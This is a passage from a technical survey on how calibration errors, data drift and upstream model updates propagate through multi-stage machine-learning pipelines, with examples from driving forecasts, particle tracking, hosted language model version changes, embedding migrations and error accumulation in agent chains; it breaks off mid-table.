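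The researchers used *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an interval from the errors on held-out cases. Two versions of it, applied to the second network alone, produced intervals that were meant to cover 90% of cases but covered 28% and 20%. When the researchers calibrated the whole system on pairs of photographs and true overlaps, the intervals covered 91%.

Gong and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, estimated depth maps differ from the true ones used in calibration, so the second network receives unfamiliar inputs and may make larger errors. Second, the correct output for a wrong input is usually wrong for the system as a whole, as when the search engine received "screen painting" instead of "Scream painting". Even a perfect downstream stage with perfect intervals would fail in such a case. The version that reached 28% already reweights the held-out cases to resemble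 the new inputs, so correcting for unfamiliar inputs was not enough.

The well-calibrated intervals also show that the system's predictions were very uncertain. Their average width was 1.14, for a ratio that runs from 0 to 1, while the overconfident intervals were about 0.3 wide. The second network had only 500 training examples, and a better network might have produced narrower intervals that were still well calibrated.

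Calibration can fail to carry over even when every stage is calibrated on exactly the inputs it receives in use. Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, shows this for a robot that predicts where a moving obstacle will be in three seconds. One module estimates the obstacle's position with a standard deviation σ_p of 0.30 metres, and another estimates its velocity with a standard deviation σ_v of 0.20 metres per second. Both are perfectly calibrated. For a prediction H seconds ahead, the variance of the error is

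σ_p² + H²σ_v² + 2Hρσ_pσ_v

where ρ is the correlation between the two modules' errors. Neither module can report ρ, because it is a property of the pair. The proof that this information is indispensable takes one step. A rule that sees only the two separate uncertainties must give the same answer whatever the correlation is, and one answer cannot be right for two different variances.

If the robot assumes independence, its 95% interval is always ±1.31 metres. The correct interval is ±1.72 metres when ρ is 0.9 and ±0.70 metres when ρ is −0.9. Baral simulated a robot that crosses the obstacle's path whenever the predicted risk of a collision is below 5%:

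| Correlation ρ | Coverage if the robot assumes independence | Collisions per 10,000 runs, assuming independence | Collisions per 10,000 runs, using the true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 95.0% | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| −0.9 | 99.98% | 1.7 | 164.0 |

With positive correlation, overconfidence made collisions more than four times as frequent. With negative correlation, the calibrated robot collided far more often than the one that assumed independence, because its narrower forecasts let it go ahead more readily. It also waited less, stopping about 7 times per run instead of 11. Calibration gives the planner an accurate estimate of the risk, but someone still has to decide whether a 5% risk at each step is acceptable. The simulation uses simple, normally distributed errors, so it shows the mechanism but not how large the effect is in real robots.

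Developers can learn the missing correlation if they record both modules' errors on the same cases. With 250 such records, Baral's estimates brought coverage to within two percentage points of 95% in over 92% of trials.

Some pipelines tolerate poor calibration. In the particle pipeline, the second network was strongly underconfident and often gave low scores to real links. The last stage assembles paths using fixed rules and score thresholds. Péron and colleagues recalibrated the scores and reset the thresholds to match, which moved the first step's threshold from 0.01 to close to 0.5. The share of particles reconstructed rose only from 94.4% to 94.5%, because the old thresholds had been tuned to the miscalibrated scores and already compensated for most of the problem. Upstream uncertainty also had little effect on the final result, which varied by about 0.05 percentage points between runs.

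### Forecasts that treated tracked positions as certain

In driving software, forecasters use positions from a detector and a tracker to predict where other road users will go. Many trackers also estimate how uncertain each position is. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues observed in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) that most forecasters used only the most likely position and discarded the uncertainty estimates. They found that the resulting forecasts were frequently overconfident.

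Ivanovic and colleagues report that giving the forecaster the tracker's variance as an extra input is not enough to change the uncertainty of its forecasts, and they attribute this to the training loss. They started from a forecaster called Trajectron++, which is trained to maximise the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigns to the true future position. This score is highest when the forecast shrinks to a single point on the true position.

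The loss does also punish narrow forecasts that miss. For a normal forecast in one dimension with standard deviation σ, the loss for an error *e* is, up to a constant,

½ ln σ² + e²/(2σ²)

The average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the forecaster learns a width that matches its errors in training. If those errors are typically 0.1 metres but the errors in use are typically 0.3 metres, its 95% intervals will cover 49% of cases.

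The experimental set-up probably added to the problem. In most of the experiments, the variances came from a Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm, running on annotated true positions. A large variance therefore did not indicate a large error, so the variances were of little use to the forecaster. The results tables do not include a version with the extra input and the old loss, so the claim that the input alone is useless is supported mainly by the argument about the loss.

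Ivanovic and colleagues kept the extra input and added a second term to the loss. This term penalises the statistical distance between the forecast and a normal distribution centred on the true position, with the same variance as the tracker's estimate. It therefore penalises forecasts that are much narrower than the tracker's uncertainty. They compared three measures of distance and chose the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap. One alternative tended to reach its maximum value, which can stall training, and the other gave similar results but took longer to compute.

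They measured calibration with the *delta empirical sigma value*, or ΔESV. It is the share of true positions that fall within one, two or three standard deviations of the forecast, minus the share expected if the forecast were perfectly calibrated. In two dimensions the expected shares are 39%, 86% and 99%. A negative ΔESV indicates overconfidence.

The researchers tested the method on simulated charged particles, on pedestrians and on vehicles. In the simulation, a forecaster trained only with large input variances still produced suitably narrow forecasts when the variances were small. The pedestrian data came from the ETH and UCY datasets, which contain 1,536 people. For forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead, the two-standard-deviation region contained 27% of true positions with the original loss and 68% with the new one. The average error rose from 1.13 to 1.16 metres.

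The vehicle data came from nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In the most realistic test, Ivanovic and colleagues ran a detector and a tracker on the raw laser scans, and trained and tested the forecasters on the resulting tracks. The table shows forecasts three seconds ahead, with each ΔESV converted into the share of true positions that fell inside the region.

| | Perfect calibration | Original loss | Distance term only | Both terms |
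|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 standard deviation | 39% | 4% | 66% | 36% |
| Within 2 | 86% | 15% | 87% | 55% |
| Within 3 | 99% | 21% | 95% | 67% |
| Average error in position | – | 3.66 m | 3.13 m | 3.09 m |

With the original loss, the region that should have held 86% of true positions held 45% when the tracks came from annotated positions and only 15% with real tracks, so real perception noise made the overconfidence much worse. With both terms, the noise made little difference, and the region held 57% for annotated positions and 55% for real tracks.

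The new method remained clearly overconfident in the two wider regions, where the distance term alone did better. However, the distance term alone was too cautious close to the centre, and some of its forecasts strayed out of the lane. Its target, the tracker's variance, is also only a rough guide to the right width, because it describes how well the system can locate a car, and a forecast must also allow for what the driver might do.

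### Driving forecasts since then

Passing perception uncertainty on to forecasters is still far from standard. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, that the common interfaces still carry fixed boxes and tracks. Some forecasters now accept probabilities for an object's type, for example when a detector cannot tell a bicycle from a motorcycle, but most ignore the probability that a detected object exists. Richer descriptions of uncertainty also take longer to process, and forecasts for a moving car have to be ready quickly.

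Benchmarks usually supply clean inputs, so they give researchers little reason to work on this problem. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, explains that the dataset's tracks come from more accurate software than the kind that runs in the car, so that forecasters could concentrate on how road users move and interact instead of on overcoming sensor noise. That helps research on behaviour, but a good score on such data is little evidence of good calibration in a moving car.

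In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) trained three recent pedestrian forecasters in five ways and tested them on imperfect tracks from three datasets. The tracks came from a real tracker in two datasets and from simulated detections in the third. All versions took the estimated uncertainty of each position as an input.

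| Training data | Coverage of 95% regions |
|---|---|
| True tracks | 26–83% |
| True tracks, with the test tracks smoothed first | 46–75% |
| Output of the same tracker | 68–95% |
| True tracks with simulated tracking errors | 59–98% |
| The same, guided by a model that sees the true tracks | 86–99% |

The forecasters trained on true tracks were overconfident even though they received the uncertainty as an input, much as Ivanovic and colleagues had argued. Smoothing the tracks improved accuracy in all nine combinations of forecaster and dataset but reduced coverage in four. In one, the average 95% region shrank from 10.8 to 4.7 square metres, more than the gain in accuracy justified.

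Training on the tracker's own output raised coverage in every combination, as expected from the argument about absorbed noise, but only one combination reached 95%. Da Silva Martins and colleagues also warn that this training ties the forecaster to the characteristics of one tracker. In their own method, the guiding model passes on its central forecast but not its uncertainty, because it receives true tracks and has no upstream noise to account for. Each forecaster produces 20 alternative futures with a separate region around each, so the coverage figures may exaggerate the overconfidence of a model that expresses doubt by spreading out its alternatives.

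*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a map that the car builds as it drives, and passes on uncertainty about the position and type of the map's features. This improved the reported accuracy of two forecasters on nuScenes, but accuracy gains do not show whether the forecasts are calibrated.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) predicts a distribution over a car's acceleration and rate of turn. Samples from it are run through equations of motion to get a distribution over positions. On recordings of German motorways, the raw forecasts were somewhat underconfident at most confidence levels. After conformal calibration, the 95% regions covered 95.4% and 95.7% of positions in the two versions tested. These figures are for each moment separately, and the chance that a car stays inside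 its regions for the whole five seconds can be lower.

These results come from tracks filmed by a drone overhead, so they do not include the errors of a detector in a moving car. The stated uncertainty was also only a modest guide to how wrong a forecast would be, with a correlation of about 0.33 between the two.

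## How drift and upstream updates change what later stages receive

A downstream stage can receive shifted data even when nothing outside the pipeline has changed. Someone retrains an upstream model, changes a unit or a default value, or moves to a new version of a hosted model, and the next stage receives inputs unlike those it learned from. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical case. A company introduces new product numbers and feeds both old and new numbers to a model during the changeover. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses an input it still needs, although the products have not changed.

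A change in preprocessing can do as much damage as a change of model. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested five trained models on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. The researchers changed only how they fitted each image to the model's input size. Stretching the images gave an average error of 49.45 millimetres, while padding them to preserve their proportions gave 16.59. Stretching squashed the head along one axis, so the models underestimated its circumference in every case. It also made the results vary more between models, with a standard deviation of 12.03 millimetres instead of 0.57. Even the best preprocessing left the error 6.9 times as large as on hospital images, so preprocessing was not the only problem.

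*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a similar effect in software that detects AI-generated images. The study scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random fake above a random real image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On images from the generator BigGAN, one detector scored 0.911 after resizing and 0.528 at the original size. BigGAN's images were also easier to detect than those from another generator, ADM, after resizing, but harder at the original size.

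### Whether drift accumulates

We can measure drift by the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If 10% of a recogniser's old transcripts contained a capital letter and 40% of its new ones do, the distance is at least 0.3.

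Passing two input distributions through the same fixed stage cannot increase this distance. A stage without randomness produces an output in a given set exactly when its input belongs to a corresponding set of inputs, so the two probabilities of that output set differ by no more than the distance between the input distributions. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) states the general result, called the *data-processing inequality*, which also covers stages with randomness. If the world changes and every stage stays the same, drift measured this way can therefore shrink along the pipeline but cannot grow.

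It can grow if the stages change too, but only by addition. Let μ and ν be the old and new input distributions, and let K and L be the old and new versions of a stage. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) proves that

TV(μK, νL) ≤ TV(μ, ν) + ε

where μK is the distribution of outputs when inputs from μ pass through K, and ε is the most that the update changes the output distribution for any single input. The proof makes the two changes one at a time. Changing the inputs while keeping the old stage moves the output distribution by at most TV(μ, ν), and then replacing the stage moves it by at most ε.

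If the input has shifted by 0.03 and each of three stages has changed by 0.02, the final distance is at most 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. The proof uses only each stage's average change over the inputs that the new stage receives. For a stage without randomness, a change of 0.02 can therefore mean that the old and new versions disagree on 2% of those inputs.

The bound is lower if a stage's output depends only weakly on its input. If the output distributions for any two inputs are at most η apart, the stage multiplies the incoming distance by at most η. With η = 0.5 at all three stages, the bound falls from 0.09 to 0.039, and it would never exceed 0.04 however many such stages followed. This helps little in practice, because a deterministic stage that can produce two different outputs has η = 1, and a stage with η = 0 ignores its input.

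In a branching pipeline, drift has to be measured on the joint distribution of everything that later stages read, because two inputs can each keep the same distribution while the relation between them changes. For example, an update to one model can make it err on the same cases as another model.

Numerical differences can grow in later stages even though total variation distance cannot. If a sensor that always reported 10.00 metres switches to 10.01, the total variation distance between its old and new output distributions is already 1, the maximum. A later stage with an error gain above 1 will enlarge the one-centimetre difference, as in the recursion for numerical errors, but the total variation distance will stay at 1.

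A small shift can also do a lot of harm. Suppose all distances are 10 metres and 1% of them start to arrive in centimetres, as "1,000". The distribution has moved by only 0.01, but the average reported distance has almost doubled, to 19.9. An error rate is less sensitive because each case counts as 0 or 1. If the distributions include the correct answers along with the data, a shift of 0.09 can raise the error rate by at most nine percentage points, though that could still take it from 2% to 11%.

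Without the correct answers, a distance of zero between the old and new output distributions is little evidence that the outputs are still right. For example, if an updated recogniser swaps its transcripts for two equally common queries, both queries get the wrong results, but the overall mix of transcripts stays the same.

### Entanglement and correction cascades

Sculley and colleagues point out that if the distribution of one input changes, retraining the model may also change the weights and usefulness of all the other inputs. They call this *entanglement* and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle also applies to changes in learning settings, sampling methods and the choice of training data.

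When stages are entangled, correcting an upstream model can make later stages worse. If an upstream score has always been miscalibrated, the model that uses it has probably learned to compensate, and an unannounced fix makes that compensation wrong. In the particle pipeline that Péron and colleagues studied, for example, recalibrating the scores but keeping the old thresholds would have let through many more false links.

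A *correction cascade* builds such dependence into the design. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first model's output. Another team may then train a third model to correct the second model's output. Suppose the first model's delivery-time estimates are 10 minutes too low for bicycle couriers, and the second model adds 10 minutes. If the first model's owners fix its bicycle estimates, the combined prediction will be 10 minutes too high until someone retrains the second model. Any model built on the second will then need retraining too.

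Sculley and colleagues warn that a cascade can end in an *improvement deadlock*, where improving any single component makes the whole system worse. They suggest either adding inputs that let the original model tell the two problems apart or building a separate model.

The owners of an upstream model may not know who depends on it, because its predictions often end up in files or logs where other teams can start using them without telling anyone. A consumer can protect itself by keeping a frozen copy of an upstream signal until it has checked the new version, but the copy goes out of date and someone has to maintain both versions. The paper draws on experience at Google and does not measure how common these problems are.

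### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining every downstream model after an update seems an obvious cure, but Wu and colleagues show that it can fail. They call an update a *self-defeating improvement* if it makes a model better by its own test and makes a downstream model worse, even after the downstream model has been retrained. If *v* and *w* are the old upstream and downstream models, *v′* is the updated upstream model and *w′* is the downstream model retrained on its outputs, then

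loss(v′) < loss(v), but loss(w′) > loss(w)

To find out how this can happen, they split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Let R be the expected downstream loss and w* the best possible solution to the downstream task. Let w† be the best model that anyone could build on the outputs of *v*, and w†_H the best one among the models the team is able to train, such as linear classifiers. Then

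R(w) − R(w*) = [R(w†) − R(w*)] + [R(w†_H) − R(w†)] + [R(w) − R(w†_H)]

The terms on the right are the *upstream error*, the *downstream approximation error* and the *downstream estimation error*. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the three terms always add up to the total. If the downstream model gets worse, at least one term must have grown.

The upstream error grows when the update removes information that the downstream task needs. An image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same representation, so a downstream model cannot tell breeds apart. This can happen because the upstream test measures the wrong kind of error or concentrates on the wrong cases.

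The approximation error grows when the new outputs contain the right information in a form the downstream model cannot use. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream model that predicts points on a plane and a downstream model that separates them into two classes with a straight line. After the update, the predicted points are closer to their true positions, but the boundary between the classes is more curved, so a straight line separates them less accurately.

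The estimation error grows when a suitable downstream model exists but there is too little training data to find it. In the paper's example, the downstream model can draw curved boundaries but has only six training examples. The update makes the best boundary more complex, and six examples are no longer enough to learn it.

### Two upstream models that depend on each other

If a downstream model reads the outputs of two upstream models, *u* and *v*, the best choice of *v* depends on *u*. Wu and colleagues therefore split the upstream error again. The *upstream compatibility error* is the loss caused by using the actual *v* instead of the best *v* for *u*. The *excess upstream error* is the rest, which would remain even with the best *v*.

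The compatibility error can rise when one model improves. Suppose *u* and *v* both estimate the same distance with a typical error of 2 metres, but their errors are always equal and opposite, so their average is exactly right. A new version of *u* has a typical error of only 1 metre, but its errors are unrelated to those of *v*. Even if the downstream model learns new weights, the best weighted average now has a typical error of about 0.9 metres.

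An update can also make two models so similar that combining them helps less. Suppose *u* has a typical error of 2 metres and *v* one of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average is typically off by about 0.9 metres. If an update makes *u* give the same estimates as *v*, the combined error rises from about 0.9 metres to 1, even though *u*'s own error falls from 2 metres to 1. Wu and colleagues suggest that related training targets could produce correlated errors in practice. For example, one model may predict whether a user will click on an advertisement and another whether the user will buy the product, which requires clicking first.

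### Better disparities and worse detection

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that finds cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. The upstream network estimates *disparity*, how far each point shifts between the left and right images. A fixed step converts the disparities into depths and then into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate networks detect cars and pedestrians from the cloud and the images.

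The old and new upstream networks differed only in their training loss, which was average depth error for the old one and average disparity error for the new one. The change reduced average disparity error on the KITTI driving dataset from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers retrained two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each network's outputs. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), where higher is better, only on pedestrians within 20 metres.

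| Task and detector | View | Old disparities | New disparities | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 3D | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | From above | 50.34 | 49.30 | 78.43 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 3D | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | From above | 43.79 | 42.77 | 67.35 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 3D | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | From above | 38.51 | 31.47 | 63.00 |
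| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 3D | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | From above | 50.49 | 48.29 | 65.92 |

Results got worse in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was 3D pedestrian detection with Frustum PointNet, where the score rose by 0.08. The table does not show how much results vary between training runs, so the drops of about one point each for cars are weaker evidence than the drop of about seven points for pedestrians with Point-RCNN.

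The losses on cars probably occurred because most cars are relatively far away, where the new network was less accurate than the old one. Its disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from 1.11 to 1.20 between 20 and 40 metres. Disparity errors also matter more at long range. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so the depth error caused by a small disparity error grows with the square of the distance and is four times as large at 40 metres as at 20. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to an increase in the upstream error.

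That explanation does not work for pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. But the pedestrian detectors had also trained on people further away, whose point clouds had become noisier. Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like, so they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data and trained the detectors again:

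| Pedestrian detector, trained within 20 metres | View | Old disparities | New disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 3D | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Point-RCNN | From above | 34.09 | 38.83 |
| Frustum PointNet | 3D | 44.10 | 46.14 |
| Frustum PointNet | From above | 51.84 | 53.99 |

All four comparisons now favoured the new network, which supports their view that the problem lay in the downstream training. Frustum PointNet scored higher with the new disparities and restricted training data than in any earlier result with estimated disparities. For Point-RCNN, restricting the training data mostly reversed the drop that followed the update, but its 3D score of 34.20 is still slightly below the 34.42 it reached with the old disparities and all the training data.

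The new network was better only on the metric its owners had chosen. On depth error, which is closer to what the detectors need, the old network might well have scored better. The results with true disparities also show that a large enough upstream improvement would have helped every detector.

### New versions of language models

Many pipelines now call a language model hosted by another company, which decides when to replace it. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The change in accuracy equals the share of cases an update fixes minus the share it breaks, so accuracy can rise despite many negative flips. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) found that randomness in training can cause negative flips even when the data and model design stay the same.

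Language models' answers also vary from one call to the next, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each, changing only the name of the model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

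| Update | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

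Every update made the model reliably worse at answering some questions. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes, so chance is not a plausible explanation. They deliberately picked tests with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and easier tests would probably show fewer changes.

The drop in instruction following came almost entirely from formatting. The test has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that allows small differences in layout. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. A person reading the answers might not notice a difference, but a downstream program that requires an exact format could reject them.

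Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, saw the same weakness in a small manual test of seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Authentication and SQL functions stayed stable, while tasks with structured JSON output changed the most. One model wrapped its output in an extra object, and others returned empty JSON. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times through a web interface, so they could not always tell a new behaviour from ordinary variation.

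Updates are especially likely to disrupt behaviour that the prompt does not explicitly ask for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 on a range of prompts and requirements. When the prompt did not state a requirement, accuracy on it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A downstream stage may depend on such behaviour because it was present when developers tested the stage.

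### The same update in two different pipelines

How much a model update breaks depends on the rest of the pipeline. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines two methods that use language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. One method asks for the grade in a single prompt. The other first writes a set of questions for each query, then rates how well the passage answers each one and converts the ratings into a grade. The study kept the prompts and questions fixed while replacing the grading model, and compared each model's grades with human ones.

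Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut the share of exactly correct grades under the single prompt from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on the other. Under the question-based method, the same update raised that share from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%, respectively. Testing the new model in only one of these pipelines would therefore have wrongly predicted whether the share would rise or fall in the other.

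Negative flips made up 28.0% of grades under the single prompt and 11.5% under the question-based method. (The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades, because the fall in accuracy would otherwise be impossible. The update therefore broke nearly half of the grades that had been correct.)

Smaller updates showed the opposite pattern. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash caused negative flips in 4.8% of cases with the single prompt and 11.5% with the question-based method. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small change at one step of a longer procedure can alter the final grade, while explicit questions limit the errors of a badly disrupted model. They did not test this explanation directly, but an analysis of the Gemini results gives it some support. In 18.3% of the negative flips under the question-based method, the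 new model reasoned correctly and then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. Another language model classified these flips, and the researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict negative flips, cases that an update turns from right to wrong, in five updates of small open models. On a large multiple-choice test, ranking questions by the new model's confidence, lowest first, placed a flip above a non-flip 82–85% of the time, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. Those questions are not known in deployment, and across all questions the figure fell to 59–63%. For harder mathematics and for programming, measures of how much the two versions differed were often more useful, but none worked best for every update.

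### Forced and unannounced changes

Developers often cannot keep an old hosted model even if the new one breaks their pipeline. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications away from retired models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. The people who labelled a sample described only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a working service, so not all of those applications had visibly failed. Longer notice seems to help. Between 79% and 98% of changes came late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, but only about 14% did for an OpenAI service with a year's notice.

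In about 8% of the genuine migrations that Kim's labellers examined, the application had failed silently because its error handling turned the missing model's error message into an empty result, an apology or a default value. One application that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. That value had the right format, so a later stage could have accepted it as a normal prediction.

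Replacing the model's name was not always enough, because some new models reject settings that the old ones accepted. Systems with more dependent parts also needed larger changes. The median change added six lines of code in applications that only sent prompts, 155 in those that also retrieved documents, and 693 in those with a fine-tuned model, whose extra training is lost when the base model disappears. Only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test, so most developers may not have known which answers had changed. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio needed a couple of months to adapt its prompts to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set of tests.

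A hosted model's output can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that a bug in August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length. A change in load balancing then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). The misrouting could therefore change the distribution of outputs by at most 0.008 in total variation at first, and by up to 0.16 in the worst hour, although Anthropic had not released a new model. Changes to a model's instructions can also affect its output. InfoQ (2026) describes a later case in which an instruction limiting the length of answers in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reduced their quality, and Anthropic's internal tests did not detect the decline.

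### Updates that make stored outputs unusable

Some stages compare new upstream outputs with old ones. For example, a search system may use a model to turn each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and store the embeddings in a database. It then turns each query into an embedding and finds the closest stored embeddings. If a new model encodes the query but the old model encoded the documents, the query's embedding may have no useful relation to those in the database.

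This can happen even if the new model is just as good as the old one. Suppose the embeddings are arrows on a plane, and the new model turns every arrow by 90 degrees. The angles between the new arrows are the same as before, so the new model works as well as the old one on its own. But the new arrow for a query is at a right angle to the old arrow for an identical document, so the system scores them as unrelated.

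The usual solution is to re-encode every stored item, which engineers call *backfilling*. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) notes that this requires a lot of computation in large systems. Developers can instead train the new model to remain compatible with the old embeddings, but this does not help with a model that someone else has already trained. The extra constraint can also make the new model worse at its main task.

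When embeddings change, the downstream models that use them as inputs usually have to be retrained. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that this often stretches a migration to months or even quarters. To avoid the retraining, the engineers learned a matrix that converts each new embedding into an approximation of the old one. In tests with users, the converted embeddings performed as well as the originals. However, the downstream models gain nothing from the better embeddings until someone retrains them.

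During backfilling, the database contains both old and new embeddings, and their similarity scores may not be comparable. *RELAY* (2026) first trains a new query encoder, which improves search before backfilling starts, and then uses that encoder throughout. In the study, calibrating scores separately for old and new embeddings improved search during the transition in 33 of 39 combinations of method and upgrade. After a final adjustment to the query encoder, the share of searches with a correct first result was within 0.97 percentage points of the share achieved by training both encoders together.

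## Error accumulation in chains of language-model steps

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An *agent*, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, adds a second chain, because the result of each action feeds into the next decision. These chains can run to thousands of steps, and the product rule predicts that chains that long will almost certainly fail, even if the model rarely makes a mistake.

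Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument about tokens in lectures in 2023. If each token has a probability *e* of permanently taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then by the product rule an answer of *n* tokens has a probability of (1 − e)^n of being correct. With e = 0.001, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, but only 0.7% of 5,000-token answers. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

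The formula holds only if *e* is the rate of errors that the model never corrects. A model that writes "17 × 6 = 112", checks the result and changes it to 102 has produced a wrong token but can still reach the right answer. The usual reply to LeCun is that models can detect and correct their mistakes, and under the recovery recursion, accuracy then levels off instead of falling to zero. The dispute is therefore about how often models make errors they don't correct, and whether that rate stays the same as the chain grows.

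Even without any repair, a small change in *e* greatly changes how many steps a model can complete. The chance of success falls to 50% after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. A single-step test would show a gain of less than one percentage point from the first accuracy to the second, although the more accurate model can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

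### Error rates that change along the chain

To test execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models still failed when simple tasks became longer, only partly because of the length of the text. They were also more likely to make a mistake when the text already contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were no less prone to this effect. Models that reasoned before answering were less prone to it and could also carry out much longer tasks in a single turn.

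Self-conditioning matters when a task allows some mistakes or a later step could repair them. If one mistake ruins the whole task, the product rule needs no adjustment, because the run has already failed by the time the error rate rises. In an invented example, a model errs on 2% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% afterwards. Over 100 steps it makes 6.5 mistakes on average, compared with 2 if the rate had stayed at 2%, but 13% of runs are perfect in both cases. The steering model in the imitation-learning example fails in a similar way.

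Making a task longer can also make its early steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking them to carry out either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In every experiment, average accuracy on the shared first steps was lower in the longer version. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of data that the longer version needed in its prompt. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps made little difference to one model but had a detectable effect on the other. A per-step error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

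### One planted fault in a four-stage pipeline

Whether a model can repair a mistake depends on the information it receives. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (September 2026), Tianqi Bu and colleagues tested this by dividing the work of solving arithmetic word problems into four stages: extracting the relevant facts, setting up the calculation, computing the result and formatting the answer. Each later stage received only the output of the stage before it.

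The researchers then planted a bogus intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output. They ran 120 problems with and without this fault on four small open-weight models with reasoning switched off. They repeated the runs with the original problem visible to one, two or all three of the later stages. The table gives accuracy at the two extremes. The share retained is the accuracy with the fault divided by the accuracy without it in the same arrangement.

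| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem hidden from later stages** | | | | |
| No fault | 57% | 69% | 83% | 20% |
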